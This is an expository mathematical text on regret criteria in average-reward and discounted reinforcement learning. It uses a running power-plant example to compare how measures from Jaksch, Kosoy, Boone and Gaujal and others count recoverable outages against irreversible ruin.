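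Rubinstein considered it a drawback that long-run averages ignore any finite interval of time, and in his 1979 paper he used the overtaking criterion instead. Under that criterion, punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off, so the punisher needs a reason to go through with it. Rubinstein's solution is to threaten anyone who refuses to punish with a punishment long enough to outweigh what they would gain by refusing.

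An example from Fudenberg and Maskin shows how long these punishments can become. Two players each choose C or D. Each receives 1 if both choose C and −1 if both choose D. If they choose differently, the C player receives 0 and the D player receives −2. Suppose they agree to play C together in three quarters of the rounds and D together in the rest, for an average payoff of 0.5 each. A player who switches to C when both should play D gains 1 in that round. The other player punishes by playing D, which holds the deviator to 0 but gives the punisher −2.

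Without discounting, three rounds of punishment are enough to cancel the deviator's gain. But to make the punisher carry out those three rounds, the punishment for refusing must last at least 16 rounds. The punishment for refusing to carry out those 16 must last at least 81, and the next one at least 406. Under the overtaking criterion, the players can always threaten a longer punishment. Under the long-run average, they don't need these further threats, because punishing for any finite number of rounds doesn't lower the punisher's average payoff.

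Fudenberg and Maskin show that the chain fails at some point for every discount factor below 1, because punishments in the distant future carry too little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the corresponding punishments last 3, 18 and 187 rounds. But no threat of this kind can make a player carry out a punishment of more than 21 rounds, because the player would lose less even by being held to 0 forever.

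They therefore use different strategies. With two players, each keeps the other's payoff low for a fixed number of rounds after a deviation, and they restart the count if either departs from the punishment. With three or more, the players who punished the deviation later receive slightly more than they otherwise would, to make up for what they lost by punishing.

This compensation isn't always possible. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose between two actions, and all three receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Since they always receive the same payoff, they cannot reward or punish one player separately. Without discounting, they can sustain any average payoff between 0 and 1. With any discount factor below 1, however close to 1, no equilibrium that meets Selten's requirement has an average payoff below 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin call such games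 degenerate, but the example shows that punishment that doesn't lower the punishers' own average payoffs without discounting can still lower them when players are extremely patient.

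## Regret measured against the best long-run average

So far the operator has known how the plant works. A learning agent has to find this out by acting, and it makes mistakes along the way, so researchers ask how much reward it forgoes while it learns. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this against the best long-run average. The regret after T steps is

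$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=T\,g^*-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward the agent collects at step t. Regret is a total, so unlike the gain it counts a finite loss in full.

### Sublinear regret

Over a million days, the benchmark for the plant is 1,000,000. An operator who causes one outage collects 999,900, so the regret is 100, or a ten-thousandth of the benchmark, and it stays at 100 however long the plant runs. An operator who ruins the plant on day 1,000 collects only 1,000, so the regret is 999,000 after a million days and keeps rising by 1 every day.

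Researchers count a learner as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that Reg(T)/T tends to 0. Dividing regret by T gives g* minus the agent's average reward so far. Bartlett and Tewari (2012) write in *REGAL* that such an algorithm is learning something useful, because its expected average reward converges to the best possible one.

Requiring sublinear regret is equivalent to requiring gain optimality, so this test overlooks the same losses. The outages on days 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on bring the regret to 1,000 after a million days and 2,000 after a billion, which is sublinear. A single 0.001 chance of ruin on day 0 also gives an expected regret of 1,000 after a million days, but this grows linearly, reaching a million after a billion days. An outage every 10,000 days also makes regret linear, even without a trap.

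### An error of about one outage

The benchmark T·g* approximates the total reward the best agent would collect in T steps. Jaksch and colleagues note that the highest expected total differs from it by at most an amount of order D, the diameter. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, instead state that an optimal policy's expected total differs from T·g* by at most the span of its bias. The plant's bias ranges from −99 to 0, so its span is 99.

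An operator who takes over the plant with 99 days of outage left therefore has a regret of 99 without making any mistake, while one who takes over a working plant and causes an outage has a regret of 100.

The error can also favour the operator. Suppose that skipping maintenance brings in 50 on the day. Skipping at every opportunity would average only 0.5 a day, so g* is still 1. But an operator who maintains the plant for 999,999 days and skips on the last one collects 1,000,049. The regret is −49 because the 99 idle days that follow are not counted. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) point out in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the regret from a single run can be negative.

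*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines regret as the expected reward of the best informed policy minus the agent's expected reward, so regret is never negative. Over exactly a million days, the best informed policy skips maintenance on the last day, so a careful operator who maintains the plant to the end has a regret of 49. Either definition is accurate enough to compare learners that cause hundreds of outages, but not to determine whether a learner caused a single outage.

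### Pseudo-regret

Boone and Gaujal avoid both kinds of error by scoring actions instead of rewards. The score of an action is the amount by which it falls short in the equation for g* and the optimal bias h*:

$$\Delta^*(s,a)=g^*+h^*(s)-r(s,a)-\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h^*(s')$$

The pseudo-regret is the sum of these shortfalls over the actions the agent takes. In the original plant, skipping maintenance has a shortfall of 100, while doing maintenance and waiting out an outage each have a shortfall of 0. The pseudo-regret therefore includes the whole loss from an outage on the day the operator skips maintenance, even if the sum stops the next day. An operator who inherits an outage adds nothing to the pseudo-regret by waiting it out.

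Pseudo-regret also removes the effect of chance. If the plant earned 0 or 2 each day with equal probability, the total over a million days would have a standard deviation of 1,000, equal to the loss from ten outages. The formula uses only the expected reward, so it excludes this noise. It also averages over what happens next. In the sturdier plant, where a skipped day leads to an outage one time in 1,000 and otherwise causes no loss, each skip adds 0.1 to the pseudo-regret whether or not an outage follows. Boone and Gaujal want this because the learner has no control over the noise. But pseudo-regret therefore measures the risks an agent takes rather than the damage that results.

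Adding up the shortfalls along a run makes all the bias terms cancel except those for the first and last states:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta^*(S_t,A_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[h^*(S_T)-h^*(S_0)\big]$$

The expected values of the two measures therefore never differ by more than the span. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) prints the last two terms with their signs reversed, but the plant example confirms the order given here. If the operator skips maintenance only on the last day, and skipping brings in nothing, the pseudo-regret is 100 and the final bias is −99. Their sum is 1, the one day's income lost during the period counted.

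### How many outages a regret bound allows

Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a communicating MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret after T steps is at least of order √(DSAT).

The proof uses an environment in which the best action is only slightly better than the rest. In the version by Shihab and colleagues, the states form S/2 pairs, each with a bad state that gives reward 0 and a good state that gives reward 1. The agent moves from good to bad with a small probability q. Every action for returning to the good state also succeeds with probability q, except one action in one pair, which succeeds with probability q+ε. Since each move between the two states takes about 1/q steps, the diameter is about 2/q. Finding the better action raises the long-run average by about ε/(4q).

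To detect a difference of ε, the agent has to try an action about q/ε² times, and it has about SA/2 actions to test. If ε is about √(qSA/T), the tests take up most of the T steps. The agent loses on the order of ε/q per step, or √(SAT/q) in total. Because D is about 2/q, this total is on the order of √(DSAT).

The recoverable plant has 100 states, two actions and a diameter of about 100. For those values, leaving constants aside, the formula gives:

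| Days T | √(DSAT) | Equivalent in 100-day outages | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 141,000 | 1,414 | 14% |
| 100 million | 1.41 million | 14,142 | 1.4% |
| 10 billion | 14.1 million | 141,421 | 0.14% |

A guarantee of this order allows about 1,400 outages in the first million days. Each time T grows a hundredfold, the number of outages allowed grows tenfold, while their share of the time falls to a tenth of what it was. The learner's regret is therefore sublinear even though the outages may never stop.

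The constants make these numbers much smaller. Jaksch and colleagues prove the bound with a factor of 0.015, but only for at least ten states and ten actions, so their theorem does not cover two actions. With ten actions and the other values unchanged, the unavoidable regret over a million days is about 4,700, or 47 outages. Shihab and colleagues raise the factor to 0.02 for longer runs and somewhat larger diameters. Over 2.5 million days with ten actions, their bound is 10,000, or 100 outages, compared with 75 outages under the factor of 0.015.

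Counting regret in outages only changes the units. In the environment from the proof, the agent loses a little at almost every step and never has a disaster. A regret bound limits the total loss, so 1,000 days of lost income count the same whether they come from ten outages or from a 0.1% shortfall every day for a million days.

The lower bound also describes the worst environment for each T, and that environment changes as T grows because ε shrinks. In a fixed environment an agent can do better. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm whose regret grows like K log T in every communicating MDP, where K depends on the environment. This is the lowest rate any reasonable algorithm can achieve. A hundredfold increase in T then adds a fixed number of outages instead of multiplying the number by ten. The original plant is easier still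 because its transitions are certain, and a learner who knows this needs to skip maintenance only once to find out what happens.

What an algorithm can guarantee in advance is much weaker. Jaksch and colleagues' own algorithm, UCRL2, acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that its data do not rule out. With probability 1−δ, its regret is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

For the plant, UCRL2's regret bound at 95% confidence is about 2 billion after a million days, although the regret can't exceed a million. The bound first falls below T, the number of days, after about 7.6 trillion days. Until then, it doesn't rule out an operator who never earns anything, though UCRL2 may do far better in practice.

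### Bounds in the span

The diameter measures how long the agent takes to get from one state to another, regardless of the reward it earns on the way. For a recoverable loss, the reward lost during the journey matters more. Bartlett and Tewari give an example with two states. The first gives a reward of 1−α per step, and the agent can choose an action that moves it to the second with probability ε. The second gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can never leave it. If α and ε are both 0.01, the move takes 100 steps on average, but the agent loses only 1 in total reward. The span is therefore 1, while the diameter is infinite because the agent cannot return to the first state.

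They also prove that the span never exceeds the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent in a poor state can always travel to a better one and act optimally from there, so it loses at most g* per step of the journey by being in the poor state. In the plant, the span and diameter are equal because the operator earns nothing during the outage. Kosoy describes a closely related quantity for discounted values as a measure of how damaging a nonfatal error can be.

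Replacing D with the span in the lower bound gives √(span·SAT), a rate no practical algorithm reached until 2024. Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL has regret of order span·S√(AT), but it needs an upper bound on the span in advance and requires solving an optimisation problem that is too hard in general. Boone and Zhang's algorithm reaches √(span·SAT), up to logarithmic factors, without either requirement. It estimates the bias from the data and restricts the search to environments whose bias fits the estimate.

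Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculate how long an agent must run before such a rate applies. Boone and Zhang's bound requires span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁰⁶ days for the plant. Zamir, Zurek and Chen's algorithm needs span²S³A steps, about 20 billion days, if it does not know the span, and about 200 million days if it does. They prove that some of this difference is unavoidable, because no algorithm that does not know the span can reduce the part of the bound that does not grow with T below order span²SA, about 2 million for the plant. An agent that doesn't know how bad a recoverable loss can be therefore gives up more reward while it learns.

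When transitions are certain, their algorithm's regret hardly grows with T. UCRL2's bound grows like √T even then.

### Disasters late in a run

A bound on total regret limits how many outages an agent can cause by day T, but not how they are spread out. Boone and Gaujal found in experiments that a standard algorithm, KLUCRL, repeatedly returns to poor policies for longer and longer periods. The cause is a rule, shared by UCRL2 and most of its successors, that keeps the current policy in place until the algorithm has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state.

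Suppose a learner has skipped maintenance 100 times and its estimates lead it to try skipping again. Under the doubling rule, it does not revise its policy until it has skipped another 100 times. If every skip causes an outage, the plant is idle for 10,000 days in a row. A learner with 1,000 earlier skips would leave it idle for 100,000 days.

Boone and Gaujal measure this by taking the late moments when the algorithm drops an optimal policy for one that may not be optimal, and calculating the expected regret over the next T steps. For algorithms that use the doubling rule, this "regret of exploration" grows linearly with T in MDPs where every policy keeps returning to every state, apart from some special cases. With a different rule for when to stop using a policy, it grows only logarithmically. They prove this improvement for these MDPs and for communicating MDPs in which the learner knows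 which transitions are possible. The bounds on total regret remain mostly intact.

### Why these bounds exclude traps

All of these bounds require g* to be the same from every state, as it is in every communicating or weakly communicating MDP. T·g* then remains a fair benchmark after any mistake. In the ruin version of the plant, g* is 1 while the plant is intact and 0 once the operator destroys it, so no single benchmark fits both states.

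No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best long-run average when an unknown action may lead to a trap. Kosoy shows this with two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to the trap. For example, a control panel might have two unlabelled buttons, one that maintains the plant and one that destroys it. If the learner presses the left button first with probability p, its expected regret is at least pT when the right button is safe and at least (1−p)T when the left one is. One of these bounds is at least T/2. Optimism makes things worse, because an optimistic learner that presses the safe button first may still try the other in case it gives more reward.

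*A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret* (2020) describes the weakly communicating assumption as a requirement for low regret. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the more exact condition that the best achievable gain must be the same from every state. This always holds in a communicating MDP, but it can also hold where the agent cannot go back. Bartlett and Tewari's two-state example satisfies the condition because the best average is 1 from both states. An irreversible step can therefore force linear regret only if it leads into a trap.

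### A fixed or a moving benchmark

With traps, one option is to keep the benchmark at the starting state and measure T·g*(s₀) minus the reward collected. Ruin then counts in full, but the learner with the two buttons cannot avoid linear regret. The other option is to let the benchmark move with the agent:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(g^*(S_t)-R_t\big)$$

The two regret measures agree in a weakly communicating MDP, because g* never changes, but they differ widely in the ruin version. When the operator destroys the plant on day 1,000, the moving regret rises by 1 for that day's lost income. From day 1,001 the best achievable average and the operator's income are both 0, so the regret stops growing. A 100-day outage still adds 100, so by this measure it is a hundred times worse than destroying the plant.

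Researchers use less extreme versions of the same idea. Kosoy describes a version that divides time into episodes and, in each episode, compares the agent with another that made the same earlier mistakes but acts optimally from then on. Entering a trap therefore adds regret in at most one episode. Kosoy adds that, in sufficiently general environments, algorithms designed to keep this kind of regret low eventually enter every trap they encounter.

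*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) describes an "average loss", which takes the T-step regret from each state that the agent visits and averages the results. This removes the need to assume that the agent can get back to good states, and it softens the effect of early irreversible mistakes. For the plant over a million days, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Outage on day 1,000 | Ruin on day 1,000 |
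|---|---|---|
| Benchmark fixed at the starting state | 100 | 999,000 |
| Benchmark moving with the state | 100 | 1 |
| Episodes of 1,000 days, earlier mistakes taken as given | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average loss | 0.1 | about 1,000 |

The average loss is far higher for ruin than for an outage, but it is lower for early ruin than for late ruin. For ruin on day 0, the fixed benchmark gives a million, but the average loss is only 1 because the agent visits just one state from which it could have done better.

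A moving benchmark compares the agent's decisions with what was still possible when it made them, and a learner can keep regret low against it even in environments with traps. It is reasonable for an agent that starts in a poor state through no fault of its own. But it fails as a measure of how well an agent avoids catastrophe, because the agent lowers the benchmark by destroying what it could have earned. Regret against a fixed benchmark correctly includes that loss, but keeping this regret low requires information that the learner can't safely gather for itself. Plaut and colleagues, for example, prove a sublinear regret bound for MDPs with traps by letting the learner ask for help.

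## Regret under discounting and the state it is measured from

Discounted values stay finite even after ruin, so researchers can define regret under discounting without assuming that every mistake is reversible. As with the long-run average, they must still choose whether to set the benchmark from the starting state or from the agent's current state.

### Regret from the starting state

Kosoy measures regret from the starting state s₀, using the normalised discounted value:

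$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\left[V^*_\gamma(s_0)-V_\gamma(\pi,s_0)\right]$$

Here V*_γ is the best discounted value that an agent can achieve if it knows the environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret also lies between 0 and 1. Kosoy asks whether this regret tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. If it does, the regret in units of reward grows more slowly than the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), which is the discounted counterpart of regret that grows sublinearly in the number of steps T.

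An outage on day t adds γ^t(1−γ^100) to the regret, and ruin on day t adds γ^t. For a mistake on day 1,000, the figures are:

| Discount factor γ | Regret from an outage on day 1,000 | Regret from ruin on day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00003 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.035 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

At γ = 0.99, day 1,000 is so far beyond the horizon that neither mistake has a noticeable effect on regret. As γ approaches 1 and day 1,000 comes within the horizon, the regret from ruin rises towards 1, while the regret from the outage rises and then falls towards 0. Low regret at one discount factor is therefore weak evidence that an agent avoids ruin.

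As γ approaches 1, the normalised value of a fixed policy that has a gain tends to that gain, so the regret tends to the best gain from s₀ minus the policy's gain. Finite losses that leave the average reward unchanged also leave this limit unchanged, but they affect how fast the regret falls towards it. For a single outage, the regret is about 100(1−γ) when γ is close to 1.

### The cost of a nonfatal error

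Kosoy also gives a bound on what a nonfatal error can cost. In her terms, an action avoids traps if it preserves the limit of the best normalised value as γ approaches 1. This limit is the best achievable gain. Her bound uses the steepest rate at which the best normalised value changes with the discount factor:

$$\tau(\gamma)=\max_s\ \sup_{\gamma<\theta<1}\left|\frac{d}{d\theta}\Big[(1-\theta)V^*_\theta(s)\Big]\right|$$

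For γ above the critical discount factor, a nonfatal error lowers the best normalised value by at most about (1−γ)τ(γ). The best values before and after the error approach the same limit as γ approaches 1. Neither changes with γ at a rate above τ(γ), so both are within (1−γ)τ(γ) of that limit and therefore close to each other.

Kosoy notes that τ is closely related to the span of the bias. Near γ = 1 the normalised value is roughly g + (1−γ)h, where g is the gain and h the bias, so its slope in γ is about −h. In the plant, the best normalised value with j days of outage left is γ^j. The slope is steepest with 99 days left, where it approaches 99, which is also the span. For γ = 0.9999, the bound is 0.0099, and the actual loss from being in that state is 0.00985. The operator who caused the outage also lost the income from the day of the mistake, which adds at most 0.0001.

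As γ approaches 1, the best normalised value tends to 1 before the operator destroys the plant and to 0 afterwards. The normalised loss is 1 at every γ, with no factor of 1−γ to reduce it. If the destroyed plant earned 0.4 a day as a scrapyard, the loss would be 0.6.

The bound is useful only when the horizon is long compared with the outage. For a 100-year outage and γ = 0.9999, it is about 3.65, although no loss can exceed 1. At any fixed discount factor, a nonfatal error can therefore cause almost as much loss as a fatal one. The bound guarantees only that this loss vanishes as γ approaches 1.

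### Two environments with no safe first move

Kosoy's definition allows traps, but a learner still cannot keep this regret low without help. For every discount factor, the regret is at least one half in one of her two mirrored environments with the two unlabelled buttons, by the same argument as before.

Greater patience doesn't help, because the learner gets its first useful evidence from the press that may destroy the plant. Each environment has a policy with no regret, "always press left" in one and "always press right" in the other. But a single policy has to work in both, and nothing the learner observes before its first press distinguishes them.

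Adding a button that does nothing doesn't solve the problem either. If the plant earns nothing while the operator waits, waiting forever has a regret of 1 in both environments, while choosing a button at random has an expected regret of one half. An operator minimising worst-case regret would therefore choose at random and risk destroying the plant. That is reasonable if a destroyed plant is no worse than an idle one. But if the wrong button also caused a lasting harm of 9 a day, a random press would have an expected regret of 5, and waiting would be better.

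Kosoy points out that most learning algorithms with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. She considers both assumptions unacceptable for a spaceship or surgery if a simulation cannot reproduce the real conditions closely enough for training. The learner then needs prior knowledge, which it might get from a human adviser.

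### One policy, or a policy for each discount factor

A guarantee that the regret tends to 0 can refer to one policy that works for all discount factors close to 1, or to a family with a different policy for each. A learner that knows the discount factor γ can use it to decide how long to explore. It might compare two safe ways of running the plant for 100 days if γ is 0.9999, or for 1,000 days if γ is 0.999999, and then permanently use the method that looks better. The comparison takes up at most 1% of the discounted reward in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Each of these policies has some chance of settling on the worse method, but that chance shrinks as the test gets longer.

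A policy that stays the same for every γ can't stop testing in this way, because its chance of a permanent error would not shrink as γ rises. It has to keep testing, but so rarely that the average reward lost per day to testing tends to 0. Kosoy describes her algorithm as not "anytime", because its parameters depend on the target discount factor. The algorithm discards hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold, which gets smaller as γ approaches 1.

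The distinction also matters for ruin. In the ruin version of the plant, the regret of a fixed policy tends to the probability that it ever destroys the plant, so if the regret tends to 0, that probability must be 0. When the policy varies with γ, the regret can tend to 0 even though every policy in the family is certain to destroy the plant. Suppose the policy for γ maintains the plant until day 1/(1−γ)² and then destroys it. At γ = 0.99, that is day 10,000, when the weight of the remaining future is about 2×10⁻⁴⁴. At γ = 0.9999, it is day 100 million, and the weight is smaller still.

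This is defensible if the discount factor γ is the probability that the plant stays open from one step to the next, because the plant would then almost certainly have closed before the operator destroyed it. If γ was chosen only for convenience, the guarantee covers a few multiples of the effective horizon and almost nothing afterwards.

### Regret from the states the agent visits

Another approach measures the best value again from each state the agent reaches. Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, define the γ-regret over T steps as

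$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(T)=\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\Big[(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(S_n)-R_n\Big]$$

where $S_n$ is the state on step n and $R_n$ the reward the agent receives there. They wanted a fairer benchmark for learners with limited time. In their example, a learner starts in a poor region and can reach a richer one only by crossing N states that each give a reward of −1. A learner with fewer than N steps has no reason to set out, but a benchmark based on the best long-run average still counts staying as a loss on every step.

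The discount factor determines how far ahead the benchmark can count on better rewards. Suppose the best steady reward is 1 in the poor region and 3 in the rich one. With γ = 0.99, crossing has the higher discounted value only if its length N is at most 68. If the crossing is longer, the best normalised value in the poor region is 1, so a learner who stays there and earns 1 per step has no regret. As γ approaches 1, the γ-regret becomes the regret against a benchmark that changes with the best achievable gain.

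Ruin adds only 1 to the γ-regret, whenever it happens and whatever the value of γ, just as it does when the benchmark is the best achievable gain from the current state. The 100-day outage adds 63.4 at γ = 0.99 because the benchmark stays above 0 while the plant is idle and rises each day as the restart approaches.

A closely related definition replaces the reward received with the discounted value of the agent's own future behaviour:

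$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\left(V^*_\gamma(S_n)-\mathbb E\left[\sum_{m=n}^{\infty}\gamma^{m-n}R_m\;\Big|\;\text{history up to }n\right]\right)$$

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, calling it standard and citing a 2021 paper by He, Zhou and Gu. This version counts the loss before it happens. If the operator is certain to destroy the plant on day t, the shortfall on an earlier day n is γ^(t−n). These shortfalls add up to at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. After day t the sum stops growing, because the operator does as well as anyone could with a destroyed plant.

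Liu and Su also discuss the "sample complexity of exploration", which counts the steps on which the agent's discounted value falls short of the best by more than a chosen amount. The table compares these measures for a certain mistake on day 1,000 of a million, with γ = 0.99:

| Measure | Outage | Ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward lost, without discounting | 100 | 999,000 |
| Regret from visited states, using rewards received | 63.4 | 1 |
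| Regret from visited states, using future values | 63.4 | 100 |
| Days on which the value falls short by more than 1 | 413 | 459 |

The version of regret based on future values at least ranks ruin as the larger loss, and the difference grows as γ rises. But for a given γ, it assigns ruin the same regret whether the run lasts a million days or a billion, while the reward lost grows by 1 each day.

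This explains how a learner can have sublinear regret in environments with traps. Liu and Su prove such a bound for an optimistic version of Q-learning, and they need no assumption that the agent can return to good states. They report that later work by He and co-authors settled the best achievable rate, apart from logarithmic factors, at

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAT}{1-\gamma}}$$

for S states and A actions. The ruin version of the plant has two of each. Over a million days at γ = 0.99, the formula gives 20,000, ignoring constants, while ruin adds at most 100. A learner facing the two unlabelled buttons can therefore press the wrong one and still satisfy the bound easily. Further irreversible mistakes wouldn't change this. An agent can move irreversibly to a worse group of states only a limited number of times in a finite MDP, and each wrong action adds at most 1/(1−γ).

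Singh and colleagues prove the first sublinear bound on this kind of regret for classical Q-learning without a bonus for unfamiliar actions. They mention autonomous driving and healthcare support as applications where poor decisions have real consequences, but their analysis assumes that the learner can keep reaching every state and action, which excludes traps. The bound is close to N^(9/10)/(1−γ)³ after N steps. At γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below N only after about 10⁶⁰ steps.

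### Residual regret and state regret

Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, use "residual regret" for the amount by which an agent's discounted value from step n onward falls short of the best value from its current state. The definition based on future values sums these residual regrets and multiplies the total by 1−γ.

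To relate residual regret to regret from the start, they express the total loss in terms of its value on day n. Dividing by γ^n does this, much as compound interest converts an old debt into today's money. The result has three parts:

$$\gamma^{-n}\big[V^*_\gamma(s_0)-V_\gamma(\pi,s_0)\big]=\text{past regret}+\text{state regret}+\text{residual regret}$$

Past regret is the reward lost before day n. State regret is the best value achievable from the state an optimal agent would have reached by day n, minus the best value achievable from the state this agent has reached. Residual regret is what the agent loses from day n on by continuing with its own policy instead of switching to an optimal one. When chance is involved, each part is an expected value.

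The plant separates these parts clearly. Suppose the operator makes the mistake on day 0, behaves optimally afterwards, and takes stock on day 100, with γ = 0.99:

| Part of the regret, valued on day 100 | Outage on day 0 | Ruin on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Past regret | 173 | 173 |
| State regret | 0 | 100 |
| Residual regret | 0 | 0 |

The 100 lost days count as 173 because each is worth more at day 100 than it was when it passed. By then the two operators have lost the same income, and neither can do better by changing policy. Only the state regret distinguishes the operator with a working plant from the one without. On day 50, halfway through the outage, the state regret is 39.5 for the outage and 100 for ruin. It is 0 for the outage after the restart but stays at 100 forever for ruin.

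Adelman and colleagues give an example in which the agent's first choice sends it permanently to one of two states. It can earn 1 per step in the better state and at most 0.5 in the worse one. An agent that starts with the wrong belief goes to the worse state, discovers its error from the next reward, and acts optimally from then on. Its residual regret drops to 0 after one step in that state. Without discounting, its total loss grows by 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, its state regret stays at 50.

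They describe past regret and state regret as sunk, because a decision-maker on day n can no longer change either. Residual regret is therefore a sensible guide to whether to continue with an algorithm. It is much less useful for deciding whether to start using one, because on day 0 the later state regret is not yet sunk.

Their main result concerns Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs and takes the best action for that hypothesis. They prove that its expected residual regret falls to 0 exponentially fast. The proof assumes that every action has a positive chance of leading to any state in a single step. This assumption rules out traps, and also the ordinary 100-day outage, where a day with 50 days left always leads to one with 49.

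### The undiscounted regret of a discounting agent

An agent may discount future rewards when choosing its actions while its designer cares about the total reward. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* therefore measures the undiscounted regret over m steps of an agent that maximises a discounted sum. The benchmark is the highest expected total reward that any policy could collect over those m steps if followed from the start.

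Its main theorem on regret combines two conditions that correspond closely to state regret and residual regret. One is recoverability. Let $\bar V^*_t$ be the best normalised value from date t onward, given what has happened so far. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\left|\mathbb E^{\pi^*}\big[\bar V^*_t\big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}\big[\bar V^*_t\big]\right|\to 0\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

where π* is the agent's optimal policy. The difference is the normalised state regret of π on date t, so this condition requires that even the worst policy's state regret vanishes as the date gets later. The other condition is that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that the expected gap between the best value and the agent's own value, both measured from the agent's current situation, tends to 0. With a constant γ, this is the same as the expected residual regret tending to 0.

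The ruin version of the plant is not recoverable under any discount function, because an operator who has destroyed the plant has a best value of 0 on every later date, compared with 1 for a careful operator. Whether the 100-day outage is recoverable depends on the discounting. The worst policy causes an outage just before date t, so that 99 days remain. With γ = 0.99, the normalised loss is then 1−0.99^99, or 0.63. A constant γ closer to 1 makes this loss smaller, but the loss is still the same however late t is.

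With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the gap does shrink, to about 0.39 on day 10,000 and 0.05 on day 1,000,000, because the outage takes up less and less of the growing horizon. The paper notes that, with a growing horizon, every finite weakly communicating environment is recoverable, even if its state is only partially observable.

### The theorem and why it holds

By the theorem, an asymptotically optimal agent in a recoverable environment has sublinear undiscounted regret if its discount weights meet three conditions. Every weight must be positive, the weights must decrease over time, and the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. If some dates had weight zero, the agent could waste them without reducing its discounted reward. If the weights went up and down, it could make its mistakes on dates with low weight. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the agent could repeatedly spend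 a fixed share of its life exploring.

For the 100-day outage, the horizon therefore has to grow, but not too fast:

| Discount weights | Horizon at age t | Does the horizon grow more slowly than age? | Is the outage recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ^t, constant γ | Fixed | Yes | No |
| e^(−√t)/√t | Of order √t | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | Of order t | No | Yes |

Only the weights in the middle row satisfy both requirements. Constant discounting and Hutter's quadratic discounting each fail one of them, so the theorem gives no guarantee for either in the plant.

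The proof compares the agent with the policy that collects the most expected reward in m steps. Let $d_k$ be that policy's expected reward on step k minus the agent's. Recoverability ensures that, from a late enough step, the agent's situation is almost as good as the other policy's. Asymptotic optimality ensures that the agent acts almost optimally in its situation. The normalised discounted sum of the $d_k$ from any late enough step onward is therefore less than a small number ε.

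This is still a statement about discounted sums, and the proof has to turn it into one about the plain total. Because the weights decrease, we can add up positive multiples of the discounted sums from successive dates so that every step ends up with the same weight. Only the steps near m leave a remainder, which is roughly as large as the horizon at that time. If the sums are below ε from date t₀ on, and ε is at most one half, the regret per step satisfies

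$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}d_k\le \varepsilon+\frac{t_0}{m}+\frac{3H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}$$

where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after date m that contain all but a share ε of the remaining weight. As m grows, the second term tends to 0, and so does the third, since the horizon grows more slowly than m. In the limit the regret per step is at most ε, which can be as small as we like.

The converse is false, because an agent can have sublinear regret without being asymptotically optimal. In the paper's counterexample, an agent chooses between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0, and takes the bad one on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps it has lost only 20 units of reward. But with a constant γ, its normalised value is at least 1−γ below the optimum at the start of each of those steps, so the gap does not converge to 0. The plant's outages on days 1,000,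 2,000, 4,000 and so on are a similar case.

### When the discounted-optimal policy has linear regret

A policy that maximises discounted value is asymptotically optimal by definition, so its undiscounted regret is sublinear if the environment is recoverable and the discount weights are suitable. If the environment is not recoverable, the policy's undiscounted regret can be linear even though the agent knows exactly how the environment works.

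Under a constant γ, regret can keep growing even without a trap. The idle plant described earlier brings in rent of 0.4 a day until the operator starts a 100-day repair, after which it earns 1 a day. At γ = 0.99 the optimal policy is never to repair it. After a million days the operator has collected 400,000, while an immediate repair would have brought in 999,900. The regret is about 600,000 and grows by 0.6 a day.

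With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the operator collects rent at first and starts the repair around day 3,040, once the horizon is long enough. The regret then stays at about 1,820. The growing horizon corrects the operator's short-sightedness because the plant can still be repaired.

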